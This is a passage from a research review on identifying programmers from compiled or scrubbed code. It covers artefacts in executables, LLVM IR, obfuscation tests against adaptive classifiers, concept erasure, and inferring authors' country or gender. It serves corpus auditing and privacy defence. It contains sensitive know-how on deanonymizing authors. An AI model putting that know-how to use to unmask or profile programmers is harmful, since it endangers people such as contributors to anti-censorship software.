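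Six of the 29 features came from the name of the source file. The compiler puts this name in the executable even when debugging information isn't requested, and the files in the dataset were named after the problem and the contestant's username. The test programs therefore contained the correct answer, the username, in a slightly scrambled form. Replacing hexadecimal numbers with a placeholder didn't remove it, because the letters appeared as instruction names.

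Ali and colleagues treat all 29 features as errors, but an auditor of training data should distinguish between them. The username in the file name is a toolchain artefact, and renaming the files removes it. Four features came from the names of functions that the program uses, such as `freopen`, which some contestants call to read their input from a file. Two came from strings that an author used repeatedly, such as the file name "0.out". ndisasm misread these too, but the author had chosen them. They are identity leakage, and a language model trained on the executable could learn them as well. Another 13 came from miscellaneous symbols and six from bytes that don't spell anything, such as the positions of sections within the file. Those positions depend on the length of the program, which is partly the author's doing. (The categories overlap, so they add up to more than 29.)

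Misread data alone can't explain why the original accuracy was so much higher. The replication had usernames in its file names and still reached only 63%, so the original dataset would have needed even more helpful artefacts. The two experiments also selected features differently. The published code contained only the first selection step, and Ali and colleagues kept 200 features because 53 gave poor results. But Caliskan and colleagues reached 90% after the first step, so the missing second step probably explains only a small part of the gap. The contestants and problems also differed, and the later dataset ran to 2020 instead of 2014.

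Other attempts also had mixed results. *Adversarial Binaries for Authorship Identification* (2018) describes a classifier that used the same techniques and the published feature-extraction code, and reached 90% accuracy among 30 authors without optimization. Alrabaee and colleagues found that the method's accuracy fell to about 20% with more than 700 contestants, compared with the original figure of 83% for 600. They too noticed suspicious features among the highest-ranked ones. Some were placeholder names that the disassembler had given to functions whose real names were unavailable, and others came from routine code that the compiler adds to every function.

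Even the lower figures are far above the 1% expected by chance for 100 authors. The replication leaves little doubt that an unoptimized executable with its symbols intact contains some information that identifies its author, but it calls into question how much of that information is in the code.

### Accuracy from the code section

Ali and colleagues tested this by changing one step of the procedure. They gave ndisasm only each executable's `.text` section, which contains its main instructions, and retrained the classifier on the same groups of 20 authors. Random guessing would be right 5% of the time.

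| Optimization | ndisasm decodes the whole file | ndisasm decodes only the code section |
|---|---|---|
| None (O0) | 81.55% | 68.22% |
| Level 1 (O1) | 80.66% | 57.44% |
| Level 2 (O2) | 79.11% | 54.22% |
| Level 3 (O3) | 80.11% | 54.00% |
| For small size (Os) | 80.22% | 56.22% |

When ndisasm decoded the whole file, data included, optimization hardly affected accuracy. With the data excluded, accuracy fell by 14 points between no optimization and level 3. The simplest explanation is that optimization removes style from the instructions but leaves names and strings largely unchanged, and these had kept accuracy up in the whole-file test.

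Ali and colleagues reproduce an example of how thorough an optimizer can be. The program counts down from three in a loop and either subtracts 1 from a number or adds 4 to it, depending on whether the counter is even or odd. The compiler first copies the loop into the main function, then writes out its three rounds one after another. The counter now has a fixed value in each round, so the compiler can delete the tests. Only "subtract 1, add 4, subtract 1" remains, and nobody could tell from that whether the programmer wrote a `for` loop, a `while` loop or no loop.

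However, the classifier had help from names in reaching 54%, so this is not the accuracy an adversary would get from optimized code alone. Ali and colleagues restricted ndisasm but not the other tools. radare2 still supplied symbol names and strings, and the decompiler's output still contained function names. Several important features from these two tools referred to the library function `scanf`. Accuracy without names may be lower, although a better classifier might get more out of the instructions than this one did.

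Stripping the symbols reduced accuracy to 57.74%, with no optimization and ndisasm again decoding the whole file. Caliskan and colleagues found the same loss of 24 points, but from a higher starting point and among 100 authors instead of 20. Picking one author out of 100 takes about 6.6 bits of information, compared with 4.3 bits for one out of 20. Neither group reports an experiment on optimized machine code that strips the symbols, blanks out the strings and restricts every tool to the code section all at once. Such an experiment would settle how much style survives in that code.

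Ali and colleagues summarize two further results that suggest a substantial signal in compiled code but have similar problems. Xiaozhu Meng attributed single blocks of instructions, compiled at optimization level 2, and identified the right author out of 282 52% of the time, which is remarkable given how little a block contains. But the blocks came from only 170 programs, and an author who worked mainly on one of them might be recognizable from what that program does. Abuhamad and colleagues applied deep learning to decompiled code and reported very high accuracy, even for stripped, optimized and obfuscated executables. Ali and colleagues suspect that error messages and format strings may have helped, but couldn't check because the code and data were unavailable.

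### LLVM IR

There appears to be no published test of authorship attribution on LLVM IR. Work on compiled programs has concentrated on executables, and Gray, Sgandurra and Cavallaro (2021), in their survey *Identifying Authorship Style in Malicious Binaries*, note that it mostly relies on disassembly. The closest work has other aims. Heneka (2023) built a plagiarism detector that compares student programs in LLVM IR, but plagiarism detection looks for shared code rather than a similar style in different programs. Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, released 50,000 programs in source form and in an intermediate representation for JavaScript. They tried to identify which of 20 language models wrote each program, and the main accuracies they report are for variants of the source code.

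An adversary who has the IR can compile it into an executable and apply any of the methods above, so an ideal adversary can identify authors at least as well from the IR as from the executable. The part of the 54% that comes from instructions, and not from artefacts, is therefore a rough minimum for optimized IR from similar contestants. The real figure could be much higher, since IR keeps types and a cleaner control-flow graph that machine code lacks.

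The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. *IR2Vec* (VenkataKeerthy, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019) describes how to turn a program's LLVM IR into a list of numbers, using both the instructions and the flow of data between them. One could compile the Code Jam solutions to IR, compute these numbers and train a random forest to identify the author. A second experiment could fine-tune a language model on the plain text of the IR, which would also pick up names and strings.

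Before either run, the experimenter would have to decide how to handle the parts of an IR file that can hold text from the source code or from the programmer's computer.

| Part of the IR file | What it can contain |
|---|---|
| Source file name | the file's name, sometimes with its path |
| Names of functions and global variables | the programmer's own names; in C++, also classes, namespaces and parameter types |
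| Names of structure types | the programmer's own names |
| String constants | messages, file paths, text inserted by macros |
| Names of local values and blocks | variable names; labels such as `for.body` and `while.body` |
| Debugging metadata | variable names, the working directory, line and column numbers |
| Compiler identification and target attributes | compiler version, type of processor |
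| Inline assembly and section names | text copied from the source |

Some of these bring back clues that canonicalization is supposed to remove. The column numbers in debugging metadata show how far the programmer indented each statement. Block labels, when the compiler keeps them, show whether a loop was a `for` or a `while`. The C macro `assert`, which stops a program if a condition is false, stores the text of the condition as a string. If a programmer writes `assert(ret == 0)`, the local name `ret` can survive in the IR and even in a stripped executable.

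LLVM's metarenamer pass easily replaces the names of functions, types and values with arbitrary ones, but it leaves the contents of strings unchanged. Deleting all strings would change what some programs do, and the developer may want the training data to remain valid programs.

Removing differences between compilers can also make attribution easier, because those differences can hide an author's habits. In *On leveraging coding habits for effective binary authorship attribution*, Alrabaee, Shirani and colleagues (2018) filter out compiler and library functions, then convert the rest into a canonical form so that the choice of compiler no longer matters. They look for the author's habits in the resulting code and report better results than earlier methods. A developer who compiles a whole corpus with one compiler and one set of options also removes these differences, which can help a future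 adversary identify authors.

### How far lifting reverses compilation

Compilation hides less than it otherwise would because programs called lifters can translate machine code back into IR. Language models have made lifters much better. In *ATLAS*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) try to recover the IR that a compiler would have produced before optimization. Their system starts from a stripped executable, retrieves similar examples from a database of about 277,000 pairs of assembly and IR, and has a language model write a first draft. The model then repairs the draft using compiler errors and the results of running the program.

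On a benchmark of small functions for Intel processors, 94.5% of the lifted functions passed their tests, averaged over four optimization levels. But their text was only about 51% similar to the original IR, and their control-flow graphs matched exactly in 26.9% of cases. The graphs scored 97.8 out of 100 on a looser measure of similarity, so most mismatches must have been small.

The repair loop shows that recovering a program's behaviour is different from recovering the way someone wrote it. Repairs raised the share of functions that passed their tests from 56.9% to 94.5%, but textual similarity rose only from 51.0% to 51.4%. Optimization had discarded some of the original form, and testing could not recover it because many differently written programs behave identically. A lifter can turn the `select` instruction in `foo` back into a branch, but it cannot determine whether the programmer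 had included the unnecessary `else`.

When a lifter does reproduce the original structure, it may be because the programmer wrote typical code. Zhu and colleagues point out that an optimized executable could have come from more than one IR, so the model has to fill the gaps with typical patterns from its training and from the retrieved examples. Filling the gaps this way adds no information about the author, but it can make the remaining information easier to use, because a classifier trained on ordinary IR could then be applied to executables from many compilers and processors.

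The form in which a developer stores assembly also matters. Zhu and colleagues distinguish between assembly written directly by a compiler, which keeps symbol names and structured labels, and assembly that a disassembler recovers from a stripped executable, which has lost them. They attribute an earlier model's serious errors on disassembled code to its training on compiler-written assembly. A corpus of compiler-written assembly would give an adversary the names that stripping removes, which added about 24 points of accuracy in the experiments on executables.

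## Why a failed classifier does not show that the traces are gone

When a classifier's accuracy falls after scrubbing, the scrubber may have removed the traces of the author, or it may have changed them into a form that this particular classifier can't use. The accuracy alone doesn't distinguish between the two. The best accuracy that any adversary could reach is

*A<sub>max</sub> = Σ<sub>z</sub> max<sub>y</sub> P(y, z)*

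Here *z* ranges over the forms scrubbed code can take, and *P(y, z)* is the probability that a program has author *y* and scrubbed form *z*. To reach this accuracy, an adversary would have to name the most likely author for every form. No real classifier can do better, except by luck on a small test set. If a classifier names the right author 40% of the time, then *A<sub>max</sub>* is at least about 40%. If it performs at chance, we learn only that *A<sub>max</sub>* is at least the chance rate, which we knew before the test.

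Suppose a scrubber replaces every name with a scrambled version, so that `ret` always becomes `q7x2`. A classifier trained on ordinary code will fail because it relies on names like `ret`. But the scrubber has removed almost no information, because each original name still has its own scrambled name, and a classifier trained on the scrambled code can learn which author often uses `q7x2`.

A classifier can also fail because it is weak. When Choi and colleagues tested whether language models could tell if two programs shared an author, GPT-3.5 averaged 54% over three prompts, barely above chance, and GPT-4o averaged 87%. With the simplest prompt, GPT-3.5 identified only seven of the 100 same-author pairs, because it labeled nearly every pair as having different authors. Nobody had scrubbed these programs. An auditor who ran the same test on scrubbed code with only GPT-3.5 could have wrongly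 credited the scrubber for the poor result.

### Static and adaptive adversaries

Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022), in *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, measured how much a classifier improves when it can train on scrubbed code. They wanted to protect programmers whom a repressive government might prosecute, such as contributors to anti-censorship software. They tested each scrubbing technique against a *static* adversary, trained only on ordinary code, and an *adaptive* one, trained on code scrubbed with the same technique.

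Their dataset has 240 C files from Google Code Jam, in which 30 authors each solved the same eight tasks. They deleted comments, expanded macros and reformatted everything with one tool, then trained on seven tasks and tested on the eighth. With 30 authors, random guessing would be right 3.3% of the time. They used two classifiers, the random forest of Caliskan-Islam and colleagues and a neural network by Abuhamad and colleagues that uses only the words and symbols in the code.

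They tried four ways of hiding the author:

- Normalization, the closest of the four to canonicalization, applies 13 rules. It numbers the variables, reduces the variety of data types and turns `switch` statements into chains of `if`. If an `if` block ends in a return, the code after it moves into an `else`, so the function `foo` would look the same with or without its needless `else`.
- Imitation uses the attack by Quiring and colleagues, which keeps changing a program's style until a given classifier names the wrong author.
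- Stunnix, a simple obfuscator, disguises names, numbers and strings but keeps the program's structure.
- Tigress, a much stronger obfuscator, merges functions, inserts random code and translates the result into instructions for a made-up machine, which the program then simulates.

| Technique | Forest, static | Forest, adaptive | Network, static | Network, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | | 75.4% | |
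| Normalization | 20.4% | 53.3% | 14.6% | 52.9% |
| Imitation | 11.7% | 68.8% | 5.0% | 56.3% |
| Stunnix | 37.1% | 62.5% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Tigress | 3.3% | 24.6% | 3.3% | 12.1% |

The static adversaries did no better than chance on code obfuscated with Tigress. Their accuracy was 3.3% in every round, which means that each classifier got exactly one of the 30 test files right every time. Random guesses would sometimes have got none right and sometimes three. Since every round had one file per author, the likeliest explanation is that each classifier gave the same name to every obfuscated file, because these files looked too unlike the training data for it to tell them apart. After one of these classifiers, a random forest, was retrained on obfuscated code, it named the right author for 59 of the 240 files, more than seven times the chance rate.

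The adaptive figures for normalization and imitation are averages over original and altered code. An attacker may not notice that someone has normalized a program or imitated another person's style, so Horlboge and colleagues trained and tested their classifiers on both versions of each file. Average accuracy for normalization was 53.3%. If the forest still got 68.8% of the originals right, it must have got about 38% of the normalized files right, which is nearly twice the static figure and 11 times the chance rate. The same calculation for imitation gives about 69%, which would mean that imitation gave no protection. These are only estimates, because the paper doesn't report results for original and altered files separately. For the two obfuscators, Horlboge and colleagues trained and tested on obfuscated code alone, and an auditor of a scrubbed corpus should do the same.

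The choice of classifier also matters. The network was better than the forest on unaltered code but only half as accurate on code from Tigress. An auditor who picked the classifier with the best record on ordinary programs would have missed more of the leakage.

Static results, which come from classifiers that were not trained on scrubbed code, are almost irrelevant for a training corpus. An AI system trained on the corpus learns from scrubbed code directly, so it is in the same position as an adaptive adversary. A programmer in hiding, by contrast, might hope that investigators won't notice the code was disguised.

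Researchers still publish tests against static adversaries only. Pordanesh and Tan (2026), in *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rewrite ten samples of Java code in various ways, producing 160 rewrites. They checked whether a random forest trained on ordinary code could still identify each sample's repository. It failed on about a quarter of the rewrites. Of the 80 rewrites they were able to compile and test, 46 still worked, and only eight of those were misattributed. They never retrained the forest on rewritten code, so even those eight may contain clues that an adaptive classifier would find.

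Retraining has a similar effect with ordinary prose. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022), in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, found that existing tools for disguising a writer's style reduced attribution accuracy by 20–30%, but only by 5–10% once the classifier had trained on disguised text. A classifier trained on text from the wrong tool was less accurate, but still at least as accurate as one trained on no disguised text.

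An adversary can even use canonicalization to identify authors. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* describes a classifier that normalizes every program before training and testing, to defeat the attack by Quiring and colleagues. If the attacker disguises a program by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop, the normalizer converts both to the same form, so the change has no effect. Normalization raised accuracy on disguised programs by as much as 70%. The method works only because normalized code still contains enough style to identify its author.

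### Clues that survived Tigress

To find out what the retrained classifiers were using, Horlboge and colleagues first traced the forest's decisions back to the code behind them. This didn't help with Tigress, because nobody can read its output. So they deleted one line or one connected slice of the original program at a time, obfuscated the rest, and recorded how much the classifier's confidence changed. A large change meant that the deleted code had contained a clue the classifier was using.

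They found four kinds of clue. String literals, such as error messages, survived normalization and imitation unchanged. Stunnix rewrote them in hexadecimal but always in the same way, much like the scrambled names above. Tigress replaced the text with code that rebuilds it when the program runs, but it left one empty function for every string, and the length of each string still affected that code.

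Include directives, the lines that tell a C compiler which libraries a program uses, show which libraries a programmer prefers. Tigress replaced each directive with the full contents of the file it refers to. The result is hard for a person to read, but a classifier can still use it to detect those preferences.

The use of library functions was harder to hide. Tigress looks up each function's memory address when the program runs, so the function's name no longer appears in the call. But C requires the program to declare what kind of function is at that address, and Tigress copied these declarations from the library's files, including the parameter names. The functions `abs` and `close` both take one integer and return one, but a classifier can still tell them apart because the parameter is named `__x` in `abs` and `filedes` in `close`.

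The last clue was the program's structure, which every technique except Tigress left mostly intact.

Horlboge and colleagues then repaired Tigress step by step, checking after each change which features the classifiers still used. They deleted the empty functions and padded short strings to a minimum length. They made every program include all the standard C libraries and call every library function that occurred in the dataset, so that using a particular function no longer distinguished any programmer. They also removed the parameter names from the declarations. After retraining again, the forest's accuracy was 7.1% and the network's 5.8%.

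They describe these values as close to guessing, but 7.1% is 17 of the 240 files and guessing would get about eight, so a weak signal may remain. They take the result to show that anonymization is possible in a controlled setup, and warn against treating it as a defeat of the two classifiers. In that setup, the defender has full access to the classifiers and can keep repairing the code until both fail. Someone who publishes a program can't do this against an unknown attacker, so the researchers still consider anonymization unsolved outside such a setup. The repairs also depended on the dataset, since the list of library functions came from these 240 files. They didn't test a third classifier with other features, which might have found clues that neither of the first two used.

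A developer scrubbing a training corpus is in a better position than a lone programmer, having the entire corpus and being able to run as many classifiers as the budget allows. But the future adversary is a large model with far more data and computing power than any of those classifiers. Tigress would also be a poor tool for scrubbing, because it makes the code much harder to learn from. Compiling to LLVM IR would remove the include directives, since the compiler normally declares only the functions a program uses. Optimization would also change some of the structure, but the strings and library calls would remain.

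### The proof that universal anonymity is uncomputable

Horlboge and colleagues offer a proof that even a better tool could not remove every clue and so make further testing unnecessary. They call a program *k-anonymous* for a given classifier if the classifier assigns the true author exactly the same confidence as at least *k* − 1 others, and assigns no single author the highest confidence. A program is *universally k-anonymous* if this holds for every possible classifier. They also require the anonymizing tool *T* to preserve a program's behavior, so that *T(p)* gives the same output as *p* for every input.

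Suppose such a tool exists, and take two different programs, *p<sub>a</sub>* by author *a* and *p<sub>b</sub>* by author *b*. If the programs behave identically, then *T* has to turn them into exactly the same text. Otherwise some fragment would appear in one result and not in the other, and one could build a classifier that answers *a* when it finds the fragment and *b* when it doesn't. If the programs behave differently, their results must differ too, because *T* preserves behaviour. Together this gives

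*T(p<sub>a</sub>) = T(p<sub>b</sub>) if and only if p<sub>a</sub> and p<sub>b</sub> are equivalent*

Running *T* on any two programs and comparing the results would then show whether they are equivalent. But no algorithm can decide this for every pair of programs, so *T* can't exist. The reason is much the same as why no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

This argument shows that no perfect canonicalizer exists for a full programming language, because any computable tool that preserves behaviour will give different forms to some programs that do the same thing. It shows much less about anonymity, because the definition allows any classifier. Suppose *T* normalizes two authors' programs and then renames the variables with random words, so that one result contains `apple` and the other `pear`. A classifier that looks for `apple` separates these two files,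 but only someone who already knew who wrote which could have built it, and it would be useless on the same authors' next programs. The proof treats every remaining difference as coding style, which is wrong when the tool added the difference.

Taken literally, the definition is also impossible to satisfy for a more trivial reason. Horlboge and colleagues require only that a classifier do as well as random guessing. A classifier that names the same author for every program meets this requirement, and no program is *k*-anonymous for it.

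The requirement to preserve behaviour is also stricter than a training corpus needs, because training data only has to remain useful for learning. Without that requirement, a tool could hide every author by returning an empty file for each program. Less drastically, a developer preparing a corpus could delete every error message or discard the programs that are hardest to normalize. A contributor to anti-censorship software can't do either, because people need the software to work.

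The proof doesn't apply to simpler classes of program. *Guarded Kleene Algebra with Tests* (Smolka, Foster and colleagues, 2019) studies programs made of if-statements, while-loops and basic steps whose meaning is left open. Two such programs are equivalent if they would do the same thing whatever the basic steps were, and one can check this in nearly linear time. The method would show that `x < 0 || x > MAX` is equivalent to the same test with its halves swapped. It wouldn't show that one unsigned comparison can replace both halves, because that depends on how numbers work. Wherever equivalence is decidable, a perfect canonicalizer is possible in principle. It could go through all programs from the shortest upwards and return the first one equivalent to its input, though this would be extremely slow.

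So a developer can't use the theorem to estimate how much leakage there will be. A canonicalizer might leave almost no traces in an ordinary corpus if it fails only on a few strange programs, or many if it fails often.

### Identification from what a program does

Even a perfect canonicalizer would leave differences in behaviour, and these can identify people too. *Robust and Accurate Authorship Attribution via Program Normalization* gives the best accuracy possible once a normalizer has merged all the programs it treats as equivalent:

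*Σ<sub>C</sub> max<sub>y</sub> P(y, C)*

This is the formula for *A<sub>max</sub>*, with classes of merged programs *C* in place of the individual forms *z*. Suppose two authors have written ten programs each. Eight of each author's programs fall into one shared class, and the other two do something that only that author's programs do. The best possible adversary has to guess on the 16 shared programs and gets eight right, but it identifies the author of all four others, so it gets 12 of 20 right. Accuracy can therefore reach 60%, where chance is 50%, without any trace of style. Merging more classes can only lower this limit or leave it unchanged, but a tool that preserves behaviour cannot merge programs that behave differently.

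Experiments on Code Jam mostly don't detect this kind of leakage, because all the programmers solve the same tasks. In ordinary repositories, a project's subject is part of the work context that helped the classifier in *Authorship Attribution of Source Code*, and canonicalization isn't meant to remove it.

The choice of algorithm can also survive canonicalization. Real canonicalizers apply local rules and don't try to merge a slow sorting method with a fast one, though a perfect canonicalizer would if equivalence meant only giving the same outputs. Algorithms that seem interchangeable also often behave differently. Horlboge and colleagues print four versions of a greatest common divisor function as examples of equivalent programs. The first uses remainders, and another repeatedly subtracts the smaller number from the larger. They agree on positive numbers, but given 5 and 0, the first returns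 5 and the subtraction version never finishes. A tool that preserved behaviour exactly would have to keep the two versions distinct, which would leave the programmer's preference for subtraction visible in the code.

### A fresh classifier on scrubbed text

Some researchers train the scrubber against an adversary until the adversary fails. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed that this failure is also weak evidence that the traces are gone. They trained a neural network, the *encoder*, to turn tweets into lists of numbers. One classifier used these numbers to predict whether a tweet was positive or negative, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race from them. Training improved both classifiers while adjusting the encoder to make the adversary fail. The race labels came from an automatic estimate based on wording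 and location, so in practice they distinguished African-American English from Standard American English.

The adversary's accuracy soon dropped to around 50%, which was chance, and stayed there; it was 49.0% after 50 passes through the data. Elazar and Goldberg then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier on its output, with the same design and data as the failed adversary. The new classifier reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the adversarial training. Without an adversary the figure had been 64.5%, so the adversarial training had removed some of the information but far from all of it.

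One plausible reason is that the first adversary was trained on the output of an encoder that kept changing to evade it, while the new classifier was trained on the output of a fixed one. Elazar and Goldberg found that fresh classifiers also succeeded on the tweets used to train the encoder, so the problem was not limited to unseen tweets. They also found that the tweets whose labels were recovered most reliably contained rarer words, which may have appeared too seldom in training for the encoder to learn to hide.

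Stronger adversaries helped only a little. With five adversaries at once, a newly trained classifier still reached 54.8%, and with ten the encoder could no longer learn its main task. A larger adversary didn't help with race, but it sometimes helped with gender and age.

The results for gender and age turned out to be less solid. Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar himself, re-examined them in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). When they repeated the experiment on tweets from the same collection by people who weren't in the training data, fresh classifiers still reached about 53% for age and 54% for gender. On other collections of tweets, blogs and reviews, the same classifiers mostly fell to around 50%, so much of what they had learned was specific to the first collection. Even an encoder trained without an adversary gave similar results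 on the new collections, so it isn't clear how much bias there had been to remove. The researchers didn't retest race.

An adversary's success sets a lower bound on the remaining information only for the kind of data tested, and the clue it used may be an accident of that data, like the usernames in the executables studied by Ali and colleagues. Barrett and colleagues didn't train new classifiers on the other collections, so the low accuracy there doesn't show that the encoder's output for blogs and reviews contains no information about age or gender.

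### Erasing a concept from a model's representations

Later work on *concept erasure*, which tries to remove one attribute from a model's internal representations and keep the rest, has mostly confirmed that adversarial training is unreliable. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022) reports that fine-tuning the language model BERT against an adversary did nothing to prevent a classifier from predicting gender. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) proves, for a simplified case, that more training wouldn't always help. If the unwanted attribute is useful enough for the main task, a representation that keeps some of it can score better on the combined objective than one that keeps none, so training may not remove it completely.

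Other methods provide guarantees, but only against certain adversaries. Some calculate which directions to delete from the representation so that no *linear* classifier, which adds up weighted features, can recover the attribute, but a nonlinear classifier often still can. Kernel methods transform the representation first and delete directions in the transformed space, which also leaves patterns that a nonlinear classifier can use. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) tested earlier methods on three datasets with gender or race as the attribute. In its two main comparisons, even the best earlier method left nonlinear classifiers 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

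Akbari and colleagues' own method, Obliviator, reduced classifier accuracy to near chance. To measure what was left, they trained several kinds of nonlinear classifier and reported the most accurate one, which is a much better test than training only one. Obliviator minimizes a statistical measure of dependence that is zero only if the representation and the attribute are independent. But this measure has to be estimated from a finite sample, and to do that Akbari and colleagues assume that any dependence is smooth, meaning that similar representations go with similar values of the attribute. Both the measure and the classifiers could miss information hidden in an irregular pattern, as in an encrypted message.

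*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham, 2026) comes closest to a general guarantee. Its encoder turns a representation *X* into a scrubbed version *Z*, and a decoder tries to rebuild *X* from *Z* and the attribute *C*. If the decoder succeeds perfectly and *Z* is statistically independent of *C*, then no classifier can recover *C* from *Z*, and *Z* retains as much of the other information as possible. But the independence must hold for the whole population, and training only minimizes an estimate of the dependence on a sample. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that training may not reach the ideal conditions, and they too test the result with nonlinear classifiers.

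The guarantee also assumes that everything worth keeping is independent of the attribute. This is false for code authorship, because people choose which problems to work on and how to solve them. If only a few programmers in a corpus write network drivers, recognizing a piece of code as a network driver narrows down who wrote it. A scrubber would have to either leave that clue or remove technical content that the developer wanted the system to learn.

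## Predicting an author's country, gender, skill or AI origin

*Group leakage* is information in a program about a category its author belongs to, such as country or skill level. An adversary may be able to infer this category even without being able to identify the author. To measure group leakage, one trains a *group predictor*, a classifier that chooses among a few categories instead of individuals.

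Authorship tests can almost entirely miss that code reveals an author's group. Suppose 1,000 people contribute to a corpus, half of them Canadian and half Chinese, and the scrubbed code reveals each author's country but nothing else. The best authorship classifier can only narrow a program down to 500 people, so it picks the right author 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% by chance. Few experiments are large enough to detect that difference, yet a classifier that predicts country from the same code could be right every time.

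### Why the test authors must be new

A group predictor can also appear to detect a group when it only recognizes individuals. If the same people wrote the training and test programs, the predictor can learn each person's style and repeat the label that went with it in training. Suppose an authorship classifier names the right author with probability *A*, and someone then looks up that author's country. The country is right whenever the author is right. With two countries of equal size, it is also right about half the time when the author is wrong:

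*accuracy ≈ A + (1 − A) / 2*

An authorship classifier that is right half the time therefore yields a country predictor that is right 75% of the time. The same classifier would predict group membership just as well if each author were assigned to a group by coin toss, so that the members had nothing in common.

To prevent this, the experimenter splits the data by author, so that all of a person's programs go into either the training set or the test set. The predictor can then use only what the test authors have in common with the training authors. The number of authors matters more than the number of files, because a hundred programs by one Canadian are weak evidence about Canadians in general. The coin toss can also be used to check the split. If the predictor still beats 50% on average over many random groupings, the split has failed to separate the authors, perhaps because some people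 have two accounts.

A predictor may recognize one contestant's habits or something that Canadian programmers have in common. The difference matters for an AI system that should not model people, because a system that learns the shared trait has learned about people outside the corpus as well.

### Country and region

Röllke, Stein and colleagues (2018), in *Stylometry of Author-Specific and Country-Specific Style Features in JavaScript*, tried to tell Canadian programmers from Chinese ones. They had noticed in their own international team that sentence structure is one of the main difficulties in a foreign language, so they guessed that an author's origin might also affect the syntax of their code. They used 84 JavaScript files from Google Code Jam and much the same features as Caliskan-Islam and colleagues. In four rounds of training and testing, the classifier was right 91.9% of the time.

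Röllke and colleagues don't report how many of the files came from each country. If Chinese contestants wrote 60 of the 84, always answering "China" would be right 71% of the time. They also don't report the number of authors, which is a bigger problem. In a companion experiment, their method distinguished 17 individuals with 99.1% accuracy, using 242 files, or about 14 per person. If the Canadian and Chinese contestants also averaged about 14 files each, the 84 files came from only about six people.

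Nothing in their description suggests that they kept all of each person's files in either the training set or the test set. With a random split and 14 files per person, a typical test file would have had about ten others by the same author in the training set. A method that recognizes individuals 99% of the time could easily reach 91.9% this way without detecting any trait shared by Canadian or Chinese programmers. Even a proper experiment on these two countries would not isolate native language, since a Canadian contestant may have grown up speaking French or Mandarin.

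Two theses from the University of Lethbridge compare programmers from different countries. Rafee (2017), in *Computer Program Categorization with Machine Learning*, reports 92.5% accuracy in distinguishing Canadian from Bangladeshi programmers. Abdullah (2025), in *Investigating the Impact of Programming Styles to Improve Code Quality*, used far more data, consisting of short C++ programs from GitHub and the competitive programming site Codeforces. Abdullah compared a "high GDP" group (the United States, China, India, Russia and Japan) with a "steady GDP" group (Argentina, Singapore, Vietnam, Bangladesh and Egypt).

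Abdullah also tried to predict gender and skill, each time with equal numbers of programs per class, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Abdullah trained a random forest on 12 measures, such as the number of lines, comments and branches, and fine-tuned the language model BERT on the text of the programs.

| Attribute | Source of programs | Random forest, 12 measures | BERT, program text |
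|---|---|---|---|
| Region | Codeforces | 65.9% | 85.2% |
| Region | GitHub | 76.8% | 89.4% |
| Gender | Codeforces | 61.3% | 76.9% |
| Gender | GitHub | 66.4% | 82.2% |
| Skill | Codeforces | 58.6% | 74.5% |

Layout can't explain BERT's advantage, because the version Abdullah used ignores spacing and capital letters. It does take in names, messages and comments, any of which could contain clues to where someone lives.

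But Abdullah split the data by program, not by author. On GitHub, Abdullah collected every suitable C++ file in a project, so files from one project could end up on both sides of the split. A classifier could then recognize the project, as in the IntelliJ experiment. One result suggests that this happened to some extent. When Abdullah trained BERT on Codeforces and GitHub programs together, its accuracy at predicting region on GitHub fell from 89.4% to 78.8%. Abdullah thinks mixing the sources diluted features specific to each one. If so, much of what the classifier had learned was specific to the GitHub data. A regional style that people carry from site to site would have been more robust. Abdullah didn't try training on one site and testing on the other, which would have been a harder and more informative test.

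Zolduoarrati, Licorish and Stanger (2026), in *Geographic Variation in Stack Overflow Code Quality*, compared code quality across US states but did not try to predict anyone's location. They took nearly two million code snippets from answers on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, and identified each author's state from the location in their profile. They then used automatic checkers to look for problems with reliability, readability, performance and security. States with higher incomes and more equally distributed wealth tended to have better code.

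This is weak evidence of group leakage. An average over thousands of snippets can differ between two states even if no single snippet reveals where its author lives. Zolduoarrati and colleagues also compared ten census indicators with four kinds of problem in five languages, and about ten of the 200 possible correlations would pass their 5% threshold by chance. The most common problems affected readability and were largely improper whitespace, which any syntax tree omits. Some of the performance problems, such as inefficient ways of joining strings, could remain in the tree.

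### Gender

GitHub and Codeforces don't record gender, so Abdullah guessed it from first names with an online tool and accepted any guess with a confidence of at least 0.5. This excludes almost nothing, because the more likely of two answers always has a probability of at least 0.5. Random errors in the labels would mostly make a classifier look worse than it is. Comments are a more serious problem, because if a file begins with a comment that gives the author's name, BERT can learn to infer gender from the name, just as the labelling tool did.

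The way Abdullah balanced the classes may have helped too. Codeforces had about nine times as many programs by men as by women, so Abdullah kept all the women's programs and only 11% of the men's. Participants had submitted just under four programs each on average. If a woman submitted four programs and one is in the test set, there is a 99% chance that at least one of the others is in the training set, which holds 80% of the data. For a man who submitted four, the chance is only about one in four, if the sampling was roughly random. A classifier could therefore do well by recognizing the women it was trained on and labeling everyone else a man.

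The sampling could also have confounded gender with other traits. Abdullah spread the men's programs evenly over regions, skill levels and degrees of code quality, but the women's programs may have had a different mix. If so, a classifier that detected only region or skill would still beat chance on gender.

Earlier work in the same research group had similar aims. *Do sociolinguistic variations exist In programming?* reports 71% accuracy in predicting the gender of C++ programmers. Rafee raised this to 83.1% by focusing on layout and structure, including the numbers of blank lines and comments, reasoning that keywords and operators depend more on the problem than on the person. This choice makes the result less useful to an auditor, because a syntax tree contains no blank lines or comments. Abdullah's random forest, using related measures and much larger datasets, reached only 61% to 66%,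 so small samples may partly explain the earlier figures.

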